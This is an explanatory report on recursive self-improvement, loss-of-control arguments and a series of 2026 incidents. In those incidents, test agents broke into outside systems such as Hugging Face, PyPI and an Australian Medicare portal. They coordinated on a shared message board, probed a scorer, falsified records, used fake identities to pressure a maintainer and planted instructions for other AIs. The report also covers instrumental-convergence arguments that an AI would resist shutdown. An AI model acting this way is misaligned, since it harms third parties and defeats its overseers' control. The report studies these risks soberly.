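# Recursive self-improvement, loss of control, and the rival explanations of current AI failures

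## What is claimed, and the terms the argument uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn help more. Leading AI companies already work this way to some degree, and AI systems now write most of the companies' code. Some researchers expect the process to speed up until people can no longer follow it, and fear that people will then lose control of the systems it produces. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out that worry at length. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

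A series of incidents occurred in the same year. In one, AI systems under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who fear a loss of control cite such incidents as early signs of it. Others attribute them to bad training goals, badly built tests or bad decisions by people.

The argument combines a forecast about whether AI that builds AI would become uncontrollable with a diagnosis of why present systems fail.

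An invented case shows that explaining a current AI failure is separate from predicting recursive self-improvement or loss of control. A company tests an AI system on a computer that should have no internet connection. An engineer leaves one network setting open, and the system gets out and into a stranger's server. The open setting may explain the whole incident, but it is not evidence about whether AI research will speed up once machines do most of it, or whether people could correct what that research produced. Now suppose the setting was correct, and the system looked for a way out because its training had left it with a lasting tendency to get around restrictions. That would be worrying about this model, but it would not show that an explosion of AI progress is coming. The model may be poor at research, or research may run into limits that extra labour cannot remove.

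The questions overlap on one of the forecast's several premises, which is that AI-built systems will have dangerous flaws that people fail to catch. Present failures provide evidence about that premise but almost none about the premise concerning speed.

### How a model is made

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with a program that uses them to turn an input (usually text) into an output. The numbers come from training rather than being written by hand. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

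*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple program. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on fast feedback of this kind, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt in those fields succeeded. Training strengthens whatever scores well, including bad solutions that the grader wrongly accepts. Researchers call the result reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure.

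All of this requires *compute*, the computing power developers use to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Training one of the most capable models can take three months or more. Compute also matters to the forecast because new chips and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once.

The third step is to connect the model to tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how this changed work at the company, which makes the Claude models. Early chatbots produced short pieces of code that people copied into their own files. From 2025 the models edited whole files. Now they also run the code and hand hours of work to other copies of themselves. A model connected in this way is an *agent*, which uses tools such as a command line or a browser and takes many steps towards a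 goal without a person approving each one.

Developers test agents in an *evaluation environment*, or sandbox, an isolated computer set-up. To test hacking skill, they might put a deliberately insecure server inside it and tell the agent to break in. The isolation depends on network rules, accounts and permissions, and engineers can get any of these wrong.

*Misalignment* is a lasting tendency of a model to act against what its developers or users intend. The term doesn't imply malice or consciousness. A single incident rarely settles whether a model is misaligned, because a tendency has to show up across situations. An agent that oversteps once because its instructions were ambiguous has done something unwanted, but that alone doesn't establish misalignment.

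### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" is older than the systems it now describes. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions of it and related terms from 1965 to 2026, beginning with the mathematician I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. In a 2007 text, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the term to a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Companies today instead use one model to help make the next, and their staff, money and chips are also part of the process, so Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" is. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that the field uses the same vocabulary for very different ambitions,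 from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research.

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a note of July 2026 they distinguished three uses:

- **Any feedback from capability to improvement.** A model that helps engineers build a better model is enough. They found this use in remarks by Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others.
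- **Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth.** Under exponential growth, capability doubles at fixed intervals, say every twelve months. Under faster-than-exponential growth the intervals shrink: twelve months, then nine, then seven. They attribute this use to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.
- **Fully autonomous development of a successor.** Here the AI system designs and builds the next one without people. This is Favaro and Clark's definition, and they add that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable.

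Later in June 2026, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become steadily more productive.

The middle use is the hardest to pin down, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gave it a precise form under another name. They speak of *self-sustaining acceleration*, which occurs when AI systems suffice to accelerate progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Write $A$ for the efficiency of the algorithms and $\dot{A}$ for the pace at which it improves. Their condition for acceleration in $A$ is

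$$\frac{d \log \dot{A}}{d \log A} > 1.$$

For the growth rate to rise, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to increase the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, counting every route by which better algorithms help research. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is $\dot{A}/A$. If $A$ doubles and $\dot{A}$ more than doubles, the growth rate rises. If $\dot{A}$ exactly doubles, growth stays exponential, and if it less than doubles, the growth rate falls even though the feedback is real.

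So feedback alone does not imply acceleration. Neither does full automation, since machines could do all the research and progress could still slow as new ideas became harder to find. The speed of progress is not a reliable sign of self-amplification either. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, and a system can become self-amplifying before its progress visibly accelerates.

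A case from November 2026 shows that whether recursive self-improvement is happening depends on how it is defined. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Human researchers remained in control of the process and used the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Recursive self-improvement was therefore under way by the first definition but not by the third. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, though they might be able to "in the near future".

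The finding leaves it largely unclear whether the second definition is met. A doubled rate over one year does not show what would happen if outside inputs were held fixed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Two months earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had roughly estimated that the feedback was rising but still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

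*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, similarly distinguishes "weak recursion" from "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when iron tools helped smiths make more iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and executes its successor's development on its own. The author sees ample evidence of weak recursion in METR's findings and almost none of strong recursion.

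Press coverage blurs this distinction. The Indian Express defined recursive self-improvement as fully autonomous development of a successor. A few weeks later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, a Reuters story about the same company, used the term for AI systems drawing on their own improvements to build more capable versions, a process that can still involve people. Someone who read both could easily conclude that Anthropic had achieved fully autonomous development, which its chief executive said it had not.

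From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense given at the start, and refers to the narrow sense as "fully autonomous development of a successor." The obvious drawback of the broad sense is that almost any technology would qualify, since almost all contribute to their own improvement at some point. But it allows separate answers to the two contested questions, which are how strong the feedback is and how much of the work people still do. The narrow sense makes it easy to treat full automation and runaway acceleration as one event.

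This report uses "intelligence explosion" as Chan and colleagues do, to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is looser and more useful than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who use the term to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, a mathematical limit that no physical system could reach. A *software-driven* intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code, without growth in computing hardware.

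### How strong the claim about control is

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses. Warnings about it range from modest to absolute, and people often cite evidence for a modest version to support an absolute one.

The modest version of the claim is that control becomes harder. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) says that AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance could make increasingly capable systems harder to control, but that reaching that point is not a danger by itself. Chan and colleagues explain how control could become harder. As people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems. This modest version seems hard to deny. Even *Iron Makes Iron*, which calls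 the conversation about recursive self-improvement "unfocused, extreme, and dramatically oversimplified", says it is a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight.

A stronger claim is that people will *in practice* lose control. This is a prediction about particular systems and companies, and about what people do in the meantime. Chan and colleagues write that misaligned systems could corrupt the development of their successors, or could escape containment and keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are difficult to shut down. Anthropic describes a slower version, in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

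Both texts present this as a possibility. Anthropic also allows that capable, well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have been unable to solve, or might choose to halt development if they could not. What people do also affects the outcome. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model, meaning one of its most capable, to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended 60 to 90 days. A waiting period makes sense only to someone who thinks loss of control is possible but avoidable.

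The absolute version is that control is *impossible in principle*, meaning that no method could keep a system far more capable than its overseers in check. Establishing this would require an argument that covers every method and every possible design, and a single method that worked would refute it. Chan and colleagues do not claim this. They call the reliable use of AI systems for oversight an unsolved challenge, and they propose monitoring and pacing automated research, which would be pointless if control were impossible.

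No number of incidents can prove the absolute version of the claim. Incidents can show that control is already difficult, and they can change the estimated probability that people will lose it. How much they change it depends on what caused the incidents.

### The rival explanations

That brings back the diagnosis. Apart from misalignment, four explanations of present failures are in play:

- **Brittle optimisation:** developers train models against imperfect measures, and the resulting behaviour breaks or goes astray outside the conditions of training.
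- **Faulty infrastructure:** people set up networks, permissions or tests wrongly, and an otherwise unremarkable agent does damage through the gap.
- **The difficulty of safe engineering:** agents and the systems around them are so new and so complicated that even careful teams cannot foresee how the parts will interact.
- **Misuse and human decisions:** people direct AI systems to harmful ends, or put them to work before the safeguards are ready.

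These explanations can all be true of one event. Perhaps the escaped test agent had learned to look for shortcuts because its training rewarded any route to the answer. The open network setting then gave it one, the test environment was too complicated for anyone to have checked in full, and a manager had let the test run overnight with nobody watching. Fixing any one of these problems might have prevented the break-in, and an investigator who names one as *the* cause is partly saying whose job it was to fix it. Misalignment can also be one of the causes, because training that rewards shortcuts may leave a model with a lasting tendency to take them.

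The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after a repair. Suppose the engineers close the network setting and run the test again. If the agent stays inside and gets on with the task, the result gives some support to the infrastructure account. If it probes for another way out, its developers have a reason to look at the model and its training as well.

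## The incidents of 2026 that need explaining

Between January and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems, or tried to, during testing or training. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. The cases range from a single agent on one stranger's machine to a campaign by about 700 agents. Any explanation of why current AI systems fail has to account for all of them.

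Most of the agents were working on cybersecurity tests. These usually follow a format called *capture the flag*, in which an agent has to break into a target computer and bring back a piece of hidden data, the flag, as proof. For these tests, developers normally switch off their *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block hacking on released models, because leaving them on would hide what the underlying model can do. The testers had ordered hacking, but that doesn't explain why the agents hacked real third parties, in some cases after writing in their own reasoning that the target was real.

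### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after an outage. In one of them, ExploitGym, an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting a known security flaw in a piece of software. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model is comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

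Under the instructions, each agent had to use only the specified flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. This left many tasks with no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to break into 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

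OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but by the evening of 8 July, agents had gained both internet access and a shared message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. Some agents acted as coordinators, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined quickly. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR and Redwood concluded that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

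OpenAI later established that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change, but the change never reached the live service. Outside Hugging Face, agents got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI hasn't named. Between 13 and 19 July they attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a computing cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

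Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own systems on 19 July. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warning signs. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team noticed some of these messages, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the outage of 4 July, security staff found that agents had compromised an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders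 handling that response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 23 July, staff began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents. Anthropic published these on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

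All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet, and neither company knew. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

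The earliest incident was in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task became impossible. It then tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic found that the agent tried to give up seven more times. It eventually got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The session ended only when the agent used up its computing budget.

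The other three incidents date from April or later. In one, the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, found the real website, and attacked it in four runs. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic reported in September that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model wrote at some point in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

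Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. It went to great lengths to get an account, and at one point tried unsuccessfully to raise money for a phone number. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded it was in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the roughly one hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

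The last case involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When it could not reach its assigned target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without anyone intervening.

The first search missed the January incident because the AI agent looking through the records overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, most of them from runs that had little in common with the four incidents, including reinforcement learning and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found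 the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

### A test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that agents try to break into, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

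In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

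AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

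On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August. It has found no resulting harm, though it notes that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on skin-disease medicines in communities in the state of Victoria, a task that did not involve hacking.

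OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but told the government only on 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for public tip-offs. Word took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to nearly 100 pages of official correspondence released on 23 November and covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI wrote in the email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo reported that the model did view credentials, and the two accounts have not been reconciled.

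Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

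### The cases side by side

| Incident | Model | Task and instructions | Outcome | Misconfigured environment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third party's machine, January | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Capture the flag in a simulation with no internet access | Administrator access; one person's information read | Yes: internet open by mistake, abort command broken |
| Real company with the fictional target's name, April or later | Claude Opus 4.7 | As above | Credentials and user data taken; records deleted | Yes: internet open by mistake |
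| Malicious PyPI package, April or later | Claude Mythos 5 | As above | Package ran on 15 outside systems; one company's database entered | Yes: internet open by mistake |
| Unrelated company, April or later | Unreleased Anthropic research model | As above | One application breached; the agent then stopped | Yes: internet open by mistake |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Unreleased OpenAI model | Research spending on skin medicines; limits on access unclear | Non-public data and program files read; test file written | Unclear; the portal had a security flaw |
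| Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Unreleased OpenAI research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploit one named flaw and use no other route | Code run on 41 production workers; four private repositories downloaded | Partly: many tasks were impossible, but agents also exploited unknown software flaws |
| AISI cyber ranges, 25–28 July | Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol | Solve the range; no rule against using the internet or deceiving people | Attempted attack on an open-source project; no resulting harm found | Internet open on purpose; some prompts faulty |

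The last column can't be answered with a plain yes or no. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. AISI's network settings, by contrast, were as its staff intended. OpenAI intended isolation in July but did not achieve it, partly because of previously unknown flaws. Several rows involve a task that was impossible or seemed so. In the January case, the agent itself had made the task impossible.

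### What is missing from the record

Only AISI gives a usable count of comparable runs without an incident (112 out of 122). Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about a fifth) included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These figures allow a rough comparison between models, but the runs were not independent trials, because later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

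Anthropic's seven runs out of 481 million transcripts don't show that the risk is negligible, because in most of those transcripts the model had neither an open connection nor an instruction to attack something. The useful figure, which isn't public, would be the number of runs in which an agent ran on a machine with an unintended connection, could not reach its target, and still kept to the exercise. Such runs may well exist, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports other misconfigurations that the company's models used without compromising any outside system.

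The Hugging Face figures have a similar gap. Tens of thousands of agents ran, but METR analysed only the 1,200 or so that appeared on the board, so we know little about how the others behaved when their tasks proved impossible. METR also had only six days on site and could not query the research model that drove the attack. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a participant in the incident, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

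The list of incidents is probably incomplete. Information Age reported in October that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was still working through about 50 petabytes of logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company confirmed in September that its agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, which they used as a message board during a web research task. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack, this time within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

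The victims cannot always fill the gaps either. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

It is also unclear whether the models believed they were in a simulation. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September after re-running parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. AISI describes its own evidence on this question as mixed.

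## The case that self-improving AI would escape human control

The forecast that people will lose control of self-improving AI rests on a chain of claims. In its usual form the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems reach the level of human experts at AI research.
2. Companies can copy such a system, so the research workforce grows enormously.
3. That workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again.
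4. Human oversight does not speed up equally.
5. Some of the resulting systems have aims that conflict with human control.
6. People lose control.

The first four claims are empirical. Researchers can measure how well AI systems do research, what it costs to run copies, how quickly better systems follow and how much of the work people check. The claim about conflicting aims is only partly empirical. Developers can test only existing models, so proponents also rely on a theoretical argument about what a system would have reason to do with almost any goal.

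Loss of control doesn't strictly follow from the five premises. A system might have aims that conflict with human aims but be too weak to act on them, or people might notice the problem and stop in time. The argument must therefore also assume that the remaining safeguards fail before anyone intervenes.

Arguments that depend on many premises are also weaker than they seem. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. That is far from proof, but it would still be alarming for an irreversible outcome.

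### From Good to the warning of 2026

The fear of machines taking control is older than the idea of a self-improvement loop. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

The idea of a self-improvement loop comes from I. J. Good's essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated 1965. The essay defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that it be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep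 it under control. Most of the later debate is about whether that condition would hold.

Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

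*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2010 the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in San Francisco, had made an intelligence explosion its main concern. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues presented such an explosion as a possible catastrophe. They said that they did not know when it would occur and did not see it as their job to predict whether it would go well. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general account of why a highly capable system might come into conflict with people whatever its goal.

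In September 2026, senior staff at AI companies made the argument in a paper by Chan and colleagues. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki), Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Eric Horvitz) and a co-founder of Anthropic (Jack Clark), according to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. Chan and colleagues describe a large workforce of AI copies running on computers that companies already own, rather than the single hypothetical machine Good had considered, and they use company data on how much research AI does today. They call an explosion possible, whereas Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow, and they list several things that could prevent it.

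### Twenty million researchers

The claim about copying is the easiest to put into numbers. A model produces text in fragments called *tokens*, each often a word or part of one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. They then need to know how many tokens correspond to one researcher's working day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

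$$\frac{10^{13} \text{ tokens per day}}{5 \times 10^{5} \text{ tokens per researcher-day}} = 2 \times 10^{7} \text{ researchers.}$$

The estimate is 20 million, but the tokens per researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The weakest step is the assumption that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power as today's systems. The count of how much a model writes in a working day comes from models that were not experts, and an expert system may need to write far more to do a day of expert research. The calculation also assigns all of the company's capacity for running models to research, leaving none for customers. But even if expert-level work took a thousand times as much computing power, the same computers would still support 20,000 researchers.

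A headcount is a much weaker guide to how fast research would go. Researchers duplicate one another's work, some problems have to be solved in order, and 20 million researchers would be sharing a limited supply of computers for their experiments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. To show why numbers matter, they ask readers to imagine today's research staff cut to a tenth, and suggest that progress would slow dramatically. That seems right, but it shows only that labour is valuable at the present scale, and the ten-millionth researcher may still add almost nothing.

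The next premise is that the AI workforce keeps growing because its own discoveries make each copy cheaper to run or better. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would enlarge the workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Such growth could speed up progress or only offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, depending on the returns to research effort, which a later section examines.

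### Why oversight might fall behind

People read, discuss and decide at roughly the speed they always have. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company because its staff now produce much more code. It relates this to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If checking takes a tenth of the time on a project and automation cuts the rest to almost nothing, the project runs at most ten times faster.

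This puts two of the premises in tension. If people check everything, their checking slows the loop, and there may be no explosion. A company can go faster only by checking less or handing the checking to AI. So the claim that oversight falls behind is partly a prediction about what companies will choose under competition, and rules or agreements could change that choice.

Using AI to check code already helps. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. But those bugs were accidents. A flaw that a capable model had hidden on purpose would probably be harder to catch, and if the reviewer and author are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same flaws.

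Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. They also accept that AI could speed up safety research, and that defences might keep pace with threats in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. The premise is plausible but less certain than the arithmetic about copies, because it depends on whether AI speeds up checking as much as everything else, which nobody has measured.

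### Why a goal might lead a system to resist shutdown

The argument does not require anyone to program a system to oppose people. The usual reason is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different final goals share many useful means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.

Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a robot that only plays chess. He argued that without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* explains that a robot that has been switched off plays no more chess, so it would rate any action that leads to shutdown very low. More computers and energy would let it play more or better chess. It would treat barriers meant to stop it from changing itself as further problems to solve. The robot would need only a goal and enough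 skill at working out how to reach it to behave this way, without any fear or hostility.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised this into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a very intelligent system might care only about calculating digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper lists five such means: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

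Even a modest goal can give an AI a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagined a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count, and then to check the checks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using more resources has no downside for the system and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

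Bostrom also qualified the thesis. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for a system that can't easily get and use them, and rivals of similar strength complicate the analysis in ways he said people did not yet fully understand. An agent may even have reasons to change its own goals, such as to become a more trustworthy partner.

A model's reason to keep its present goals matters most for self-improvement. A model with unwanted aims has a reason to build them into its successor. But if it doesn't know how to do that reliably, it has a reason not to build the successor at all, like Good's selfish machine. Such a model might slow the loop down or deceive its developers about why progress had stalled.

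Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the thesis mathematically in 2021. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and prove that in many environments the best strategies for random goals tend to lead towards high-power situations. For example, an agent might have to choose between two paths, one ending in shutdown and the other leading to a choice of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes gets a random score, the best one lies on the second path 75% of the time, so the best plan for 75% of random goals avoids shutdown.

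The toy case falls well short of showing that AI would escape human control. Training doesn't pick goals at random, and developers can reward a model for shutting down when told to. Choosing the path with more options is also very different from overpowering the person who can shut the model down.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the main philosophical criticism. He argues that the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that the thesis's leading defences fail to establish one. He examines the informal argument from misalignment and the formal theorems, concentrating on the work of Turner and colleagues. Showing that power is useful for many goals does not establish that real systems would seek enough of it to threaten humanity.

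A year earlier, Tarsney (2025) had offered a partial reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The paper concludes that the thesis contains at least some truth but may not predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. For example, whether an agent gains more power by controlling a bank or a laboratory depends on what it is trying to do. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because such power makes almost any goal easier to reach.

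An intelligence explosion might produce systems with a real chance of taking over, and the instrumental convergence thesis would then be a serious reason for concern. But the thesis can't show that any system will get that far, so the argument still depends on the earlier premises about research, copying and oversight. The thesis supports only a weak prediction about a present-day agent with little chance of taking over anything.

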